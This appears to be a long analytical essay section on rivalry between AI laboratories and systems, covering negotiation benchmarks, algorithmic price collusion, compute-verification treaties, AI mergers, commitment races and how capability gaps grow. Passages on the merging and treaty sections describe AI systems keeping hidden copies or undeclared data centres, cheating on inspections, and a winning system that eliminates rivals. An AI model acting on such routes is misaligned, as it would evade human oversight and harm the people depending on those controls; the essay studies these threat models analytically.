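Other tests suggest that greater skill keeps improving the terms of a deal after it has mostly stopped improving the chance of reaching one. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations with a simulated opponent. The leading models had little room to reach deals more often, but they still differed in how much of the available profit they won, which is the part of bargaining that resembles a contest. In *PieArena* (2026), models negotiated against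 each other, and the scores of several leading models were too close to separate. Extra software to structure their reasoning helped weak models a lot and the leaders only modestly. But GPT-5 had a clear lead when price was the only issue, so the leaders weren't equally good at everything.

Understanding an opponent doesn't guarantee a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports on negotiations between AI agents over ten terms of a car sale. In some trials, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The agents reasoned accurately about these priorities but rarely demanded anything in return for their concessions. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is ideal, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. With 100 trials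 in each condition, the buyer's gain is clear, but the seller's loss could be chance. The final price depended much more on the first offer than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues tested only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may make better use of the information they have. Still, their result shows that returns to one part of cognition can depend on another, because better predictions of a rival's preferences are of little use to an agent that responds by satisfying them.

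Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, report that bargaining ability does not improve with better models. But they tested only four of OpenAI's smaller models, each negotiating with itself over a house, so no stronger model faced a weaker one. Their more useful finding is that agents told they had good alternatives or plenty of time mostly opened with the same extreme offers as agents told they had neither. Fearon's link between a bargainer's strength and its share requires bargainers to respond to what would happen if talks failed, and these models often didn't.

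### Eight rounds of cheating

The two laboratories each spend 25 on a prize of 100 and net 25 on average. If they agreed to spend only 5 each, each would still win half the time and would net 45 on average.

Each laboratory would then be tempted to cheat. One that secretly spent 17.4 would win 78% of the time and net about 60. Suppose the contest repeats every round, the laboratories value each round at 90% of the one before, and the agreement ends permanently once cheating is discovered. Cheating is then profitable only if the other side would take at least eight rounds to notice.

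Deeper cuts in spending are harder to police. If the laboratories agreed to spend just 1 each, one that cheated could win 90% of the time by spending 9. To deter this, the others would have to discover the cheating within five rounds. A small secret improvement is also worth more the closer rivals come to giving up the contest.

The possibility of rapid improvement can also prevent agreement in the first place. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war because the side gaining strength can't commit to sharing later. Suppose Fearon's two people have $100 to divide every year for four years, and a fight now would settle who gets all of it. The second person expects $180 from fighting now. If the first person's chance of winning will rise to 95% by next year, the second will then be too weak to demand anything, since a fight over the remaining $300 would bring in an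 average of $15 and cost $20. Even getting all of this year's $100 wouldn't make waiting worthwhile. If the first person's chance will rise only to 55%, the second can still expect $115 from a fight next year, so getting more than $65 this year makes waiting better than fighting now.

### Programs that learn not to undercut

Companies' pricing programs may learn to limit competition without anyone telling them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

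This also seems to happen outside simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and used their price changes to infer when each had started using pricing software. In local markets with only two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

A program can detect a rival's price almost at once, so a secret price cut is nearly impossible. But a firm can still improve in other ways secretly. A station that forecasts demand better or buys its fuel more cheaply keeps the profit without provoking a response. Collusion removes the return to undercutting, but it may increase the return to being smarter in other ways, because each extra customer brings in more profit when prices are high.

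A rival that changes its program might also break the arrangement by accident. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) gave new partners to programs that had learned to collude. Prices fell back towards the competitive level because the programs had learned habits that suited only their original partners. Language models may be more flexible. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that GPT-4-based agents quickly settled on high prices without being told to collude.

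### Counting chips

Governments could instead agree to limit the computing power used to train AI. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of how they trained it. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, while governments tracked chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

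Such a system would make a large secret training run difficult, but wouldn't reveal a better algorithm. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress is equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing power. If a tenfold increase adds 400 Elo points, a laboratory that made two years of progress in secret while its rival stood still would win eight times out of nine, even if both used the permitted number of chips.

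When the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and aircraft carriers but not of its cruisers, navies competed by building powerful cruisers. A limit on AI training might similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which would raise the return to the kind of cognition that the agreement was meant to make less valuable. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient algorithms as well as large training runs. The restriction on research is much harder to check, because a few people can do such research with little equipment.

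Closer inspection could catch more cheating, but it might also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often reject inspections because evidence that they are obeying an agreement can also expose their weaknesses. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code to look for forbidden improvements could copy the permitted ones. Developers that are ahead would object most. Such leaks would keep rivals near parity but give each less reason to improve.

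### Merging goals

AI systems might be able to make agreements that people can't. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that two of them could merge into one agent whose goal combines theirs. A simple version gives the goals weights and maximises

$$U = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

If each system values resources logarithmically, so that doubling them is always worth the same amount, the merged agent devotes a fraction $w$ of them to the first goal. The rivals would have to negotiate $w$, and if it followed their odds of winning a fight, each would have a reason to get stronger before the merger. Afterwards they would have nothing left to compete for. (If each valued every unit of resources equally, this formula would give everything to the goal with the larger weight, and a tiny lead before the merger could decide the entire outcome.)

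Good judgement could stay useful for longer. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when two parties with different beliefs share one agent, the most efficient arrangement shifts priority towards the party whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose the two start with equal weights, and the first puts the chance of a chip shortage at 80% while the second puts it at 20%. If the shortage happens, the weights become 80% and 20%. Both accept this in advance because each expects to gain weight. A system about to merge therefore has a reason to improve its forecasts first, even if fighting strength has no effect on the terms.

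Tim Freeman has suggested a way for two AI systems to merge without trusting each other. They build a new agent together, watching every step, then hand over their resources to it and shut themselves down. A system that has shut down can't improve in secret, but one with a hidden copy or an undeclared data centre could keep part of itself out of the merger and compete again later. Hidden copies would help an AI system deter an attack, but they would also make it a less trustworthy partner.

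Systems could also stay separate and prove how they will behave. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. In this game, each side gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that both find the proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A cleverer opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates without such a proof.

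Reading a large neural network's billions of parameters doesn't yet let anyone prove much about how it will behave. Even a perfect proof would cover only the program the agent reveals. To rule out secret improvement, the rival would also need to know that the agent is running that program and isn't training a better one elsewhere, which brings back the problem of inspecting hardware.

### Deciding before thinking

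Agents that can make binding commitments may have a reason to make them as early as possible. In *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo warns that this could lead them to make disastrous commitments before thinking carefully. Suppose the first person in Fearon's example irrevocably commits to taking $69 or fighting. The second then does slightly better by accepting $31 than by fighting for an expected $30. If they usually split the saved costs equally, committing first is worth as much as a lead of about 139 Elo points. But if both commit to taking $69, they fight and expect $30 each.

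Thinking longer can therefore hurt an agent, because a rival may commit in the meantime. Being good at predicting rivals might even encourage them to commit, since a rival has more reason to do so if it knows the agent will foresee its commitment and give way.

Thinking still helps an agent choose the right demand. Suppose the first person thinks a fight is equally likely to cost the second $20 or $10, in which case the second would concede up to $70 or $60 respectively. Demanding $59 is safe, while demanding $69 leads to a fight half the time and yields only $49.50 on average. An hour of investigation would reveal the second person's cost and raise the first person's average to $64. But if the second commits during that hour, the first gets only $31, so investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 15%.

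Like the race between traders, this contest can reward speed at the expense of careful reasoning. An agent that could investigate in a minute instead of an hour would run much less risk, so faster thinking would still be valuable even where extra thinking time no longer helped. A commitment works only if the rival sees it, but the improvements that let an agent commit sooner work even when hidden, and nothing in the race itself prevents an agent from hiding them.

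Rivals might be able to make a clash less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who send representatives to bargain for them. The people could agree in advance that if their representatives make incompatible demands, they will replace the fight with something less destructive, such as a coin toss for the $100. That would raise each side's expected result after a clash from $30 to $50. But the representatives would have to bargain as though a clash still led to a fight, or they would make extreme demands more often. Each side would therefore need to check the other's instructions, and secretly changing them would be another way to cheat.

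## How long do rival systems stay close enough for the argument to apply?

Rivals don't have to be exactly equal, since an extra Elo point is worth at least half as much as it is at parity until the gap reaches about 306 points. In the ratio form, that gap is a lead of 5.8 to 1 when $m$ is 1, but only 1.2 to 1 when $m$ is 10. Beyond it, neither side gains much from getting slightly better, and if one side wins for good, no contest remains to reward improvement. How long the argument applies therefore depends on how fast gaps grow and how decisive the contest is.

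### The gaps in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in early November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Fable 5.1 and slightly behind the two models then sharing the lead.

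Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no obvious trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Between releases the lag grows by a day every day, so Kimi's rose from 64 to 93 days in a month.

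Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, but that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. In practice, the gap tends to reopen when a closed lab releases a new model.

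The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The newest evidence is *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June at attacking simulated networks. AISI had estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and thinks the lag has broadly held since then.

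All these figures compare published models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and those are the systems most likely to matter in a serious conflict.

### Level on average

Two systems can nearly tie on a general index while one is clearly ahead in a particular contest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared two earlier models that scored 166 and 164 overall. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a benchmark covering 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering.

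Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither successor met the standard Epoch expects of employees, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The October test had only 11 tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change such an average considerably. Even so, a customer choosing a model for this kind of work would not regard Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as equal.

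How much a gap matters also depends on the contest's decisiveness, $m$. Suppose strength is proportional to the length of task a system can handle, so that a four-month lead makes closed models 1.74 times as strong as open ones. With $m = 1$, closed models would win 64% of the time, and another 1% of strength would raise their chance of winning by 93% as much as it would at parity. With $m = 5$, they would win 94% of the time, and another 1% would raise their chance by only 22% as much as at parity.

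Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies each side can run. If two laboratories have identical models but one has ten times as many chips, that laboratory can run ten times as many experiments, and in the innovation tournament it would have the best idea 91% of the time.

### When one budget grows faster

Whether gaps close in the long run depends on what one measures. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares two developers that both start with $1,000 for training. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and better algorithms make that computing go 2.8 times as far. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. The richer developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually.

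The paper measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss has a floor, and the part above the floor falls as a power of compute. After $t$ years the richer developer's advantage is

$$\Delta L = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[3.9^{-\alpha t}-14^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

where $C_0$ is the starting compute, $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is 0.155. This rises for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the richer developer is spending about 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is only 44% of what it was at the peak. An older estimate of $\alpha$ puts the peak at about ten years instead.

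In the historical data, the best models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the overall leaders, but the gap between the leaders and the best models of a fixed size looked constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, from July 2026 and partly by the same researchers, works out when this convergence happens. Let $P(C)$ be performance with effective compute $C$. The poorer developer's compute grows by a factor $a$ each year and the richer one's by a larger factor $b$. If $P$ has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap closes. If $P$ has no limit but eventually grows in a regular way, then

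$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0)-P(a^tC_0)\right]=0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C}=0$$

The gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This function grows extremely slowly, rising by the same fixed amount each time a developer squares its compute, from a thousand units to a million and then to a trillion.

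The double logarithm arises because 14 is about 3.9 to the power 1.93, so in the long run the richer developer's compute is roughly the poorer one's raised to the power 1.93. The first logarithm turns this into a ratio of 1.93, and the second turns the ratio into a constant gap of about 0.66. Any measure that grows faster than $\log\log C$ leaves a lasting gap, and often a widening one.

Playing strength grows much faster than that. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points, the richer developer's lead grows by about 221 points a year. If the two start level, an additional point is worth half as much after only 17 months. So two developers can converge on text prediction while one of them becomes too weak to compete in a game, at least until both approach perfect play. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* allows for this exception, since an opponent in an adversarial setting looks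 for situations that its rival handles badly.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that even a cheap phone can now beat any world champion at chess, so extra strength helps an engine only against other engines. Its example outside games is a pair of hypothetical software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and task length has no obvious limit. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while the second will keep paying for the best.

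The paper's framework doesn't cover rewards that depend only on rank, because these depend on the rival's capability as well as one's own. A contract that always went to the best model would go to the richer developer however small the gap became. With a real test, though, the worse model can sometimes win by luck. If one model fails one task in 1,000 and another fails two, and the contract goes to whichever makes fewer mistakes on a 1,000-task test, the better model wins about 61% of the time, ties 21% and loses 18%. If both become ten times as reliable, they tie 76% of the time. The buyer would then need a longer or harder test to keep the improvement valuable, much as chess organisers need unbalanced openings to avoid draws.

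### Research that speeds up research

So far the richer developer has had only more money, but AI that does AI research could also give it faster progress. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses 2025 estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They estimate that recent software progress was equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could plausibly make that progress three to six times as fast.

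A steady lag in months is reassuring only if the pace of progress stays the same, because faster progress turns the same lag into a larger gap in effective compute. If effective compute doubles every six months, a system three months behind faces a rival with 1.4 times its effective compute. If progress becomes four times as fast for both, three months is two doublings and the rival has four times as much. The leader's chance of winning then rises from 59% to 80% with $m = 1$, and from 85% to 99.9% with $m = 5$.

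Sytsma's RAND report models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. These gaps can reinforce each other. Better AI may directly help to produce better AI. It also gets used more widely, and experience from that use improves it. Income from wider use pays for hardware, which allows still wider use. But the follower shrinks the gaps through imitation and investment.

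Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the quality gap $x$ and the deployment gap $z$:

$$\dot x = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot z = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The dots mean rates of change. A negative $\lambda$ means a gap shrinks on its own, $\beta$ is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and $\rho$ is how strongly better technology widens its use. Both gaps close if $\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0$ and $\beta\rho<\lambda_x\lambda_z$.

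Suppose each gap would shrink at 20% a year on its own. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, it eventually doubles about every seven years. Neither case involves AI improving itself. Scarce hardware can slow this process, but the leader has more income to buy hardware, so the shortage may protect its lead.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and the blocs converged in about 20% of them. The leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long its head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In 96% of those extreme cases, AI progress was directly self-reinforcing. In the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, so an economy can be on a diverging path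 and still have a close rival for decades.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because most of the divergence follows from the range Sytsma chose for $\lambda_x$. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so progress is self-reinforcing in five draws out of eight, and all of those diverge whatever the other values are.

The upper value of 0.5 also involves a loose conversion. Sytsma derives it from an estimate that a leader with automated research would improve its relative quality by roughly 65% a year, then uses it as the rate at which an existing gap compounds. That understates how fast a small lead would grow at first and overstates how fast a large one would grow later. Treating quality as strength in a contest, and ignoring deployment and hardware, the two readings give different answers to how long a small improvement keeps at least half its value at parity:

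| How the gap changes | $m=1$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% lead compounds at 0.5 a year | 5.8 years | 1.2 years |
| One of two equal rivals starts improving its relative quality by 65% a year | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| A 10% lead halves every five years | indefinitely | indefinitely |

The follower's chance to respond may also be short. In further simulations, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's chip supply and slow its research and investment once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest intervention prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% with it. Intervening earlier helped more than imposing stronger measures.

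### Copying the leader

Moonshot AI's three-month lag is surprisingly short given how unequal the hardware is. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold advantage would let the American side win 92% of the time if it had the same effect as in Hex, and 75% if it had the same effect as in Connect Four. National totals include chips not used for training, and one laboratory may have far more computing power than its country's average. But the comparison suggests that followers benefit a lot from things other than chips.

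Some progress is shared, because developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. A follower that knows an approach works can also skip the earlier failures, and developers can train small models on the answers of large ones. Stealing the leader's model would close the gap in a day, but only until the leader's next advance. If leaders kept their methods secret, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts that followers would catch up more slowly. On bounded measures they would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress remained shared.

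Copying keeps rivals near parity, as the argument requires, but it also makes each gain short-lived. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for income of 100 a year, and an improvement would raise one laboratory's share from 50% to 60%. The improvement earns that laboratory an extra 10 if the rival takes a year to copy it, but only 2.5 if the rival takes three months. The laboratory should therefore be willing to pay 5 for the improvement in the first case but not in the second.

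The follower has even less reason to fund discoveries that it can soon copy for almost nothing. If both laboratories prefer to wait and copy, they can stay equally capable without either improving much. Secrecy restores the incentive to innovate, but it also risks widening the gap between their capabilities.

If the gap between rivals keeps growing, each improvement changes the leader's odds of winning less than the one before. An improvement may still be worthwhile for a while if it makes later ones cheaper to develop, but only if those later ones are useful too. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Small improvements also aren't worth much to a follower that is far behind. It might do better to protect its means of retaliation, bargain while it still has something to offer, or try to slow the leader down.

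### Winning for good

Even a large lead does not guarantee permanent victory. Suppose a leader must win a contest every year to survive. With a 99% chance of winning each year, it has only a 61% chance of lasting 50 years. Raising its yearly chance to 99.9% would increase that to 95%. So a leader that looks safe in any one year may still have a strong reason to improve. With $m = 1$, however, this improvement would require ten times the strength, so preventing some of the contests might take fewer resources.

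Economic dominance in Sytsma's sense isn't permanent victory either. Sytsma's report says that even a hundredfold income gap needn't last forever or let the leader force its will on anyone. Rivalry ends only if the winner can destroy its competitors, absorb them or stop them from ever competing again.

The prospect of such a victory makes improvement more valuable beforehand. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 every year and value each year's prize at 90% of the previous year's. With $m = 1$, being 1% stronger this year is worth 0.25. If this year's winner would also take every later prize, the stakes rise to 1,000 and the same 1% is worth 2.5.

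Once one system has won, it gains nothing from being stronger than a rival, because it no longer has one. A winner that wanted to cure one disease could stop improving once it had the cure. One that wanted as many paperclips as possible might keep improving, but only as long as greater intelligence helped it make more paperclips. It would also have to improve carefully, since a more capable successor with slightly different goals would be a new rival.
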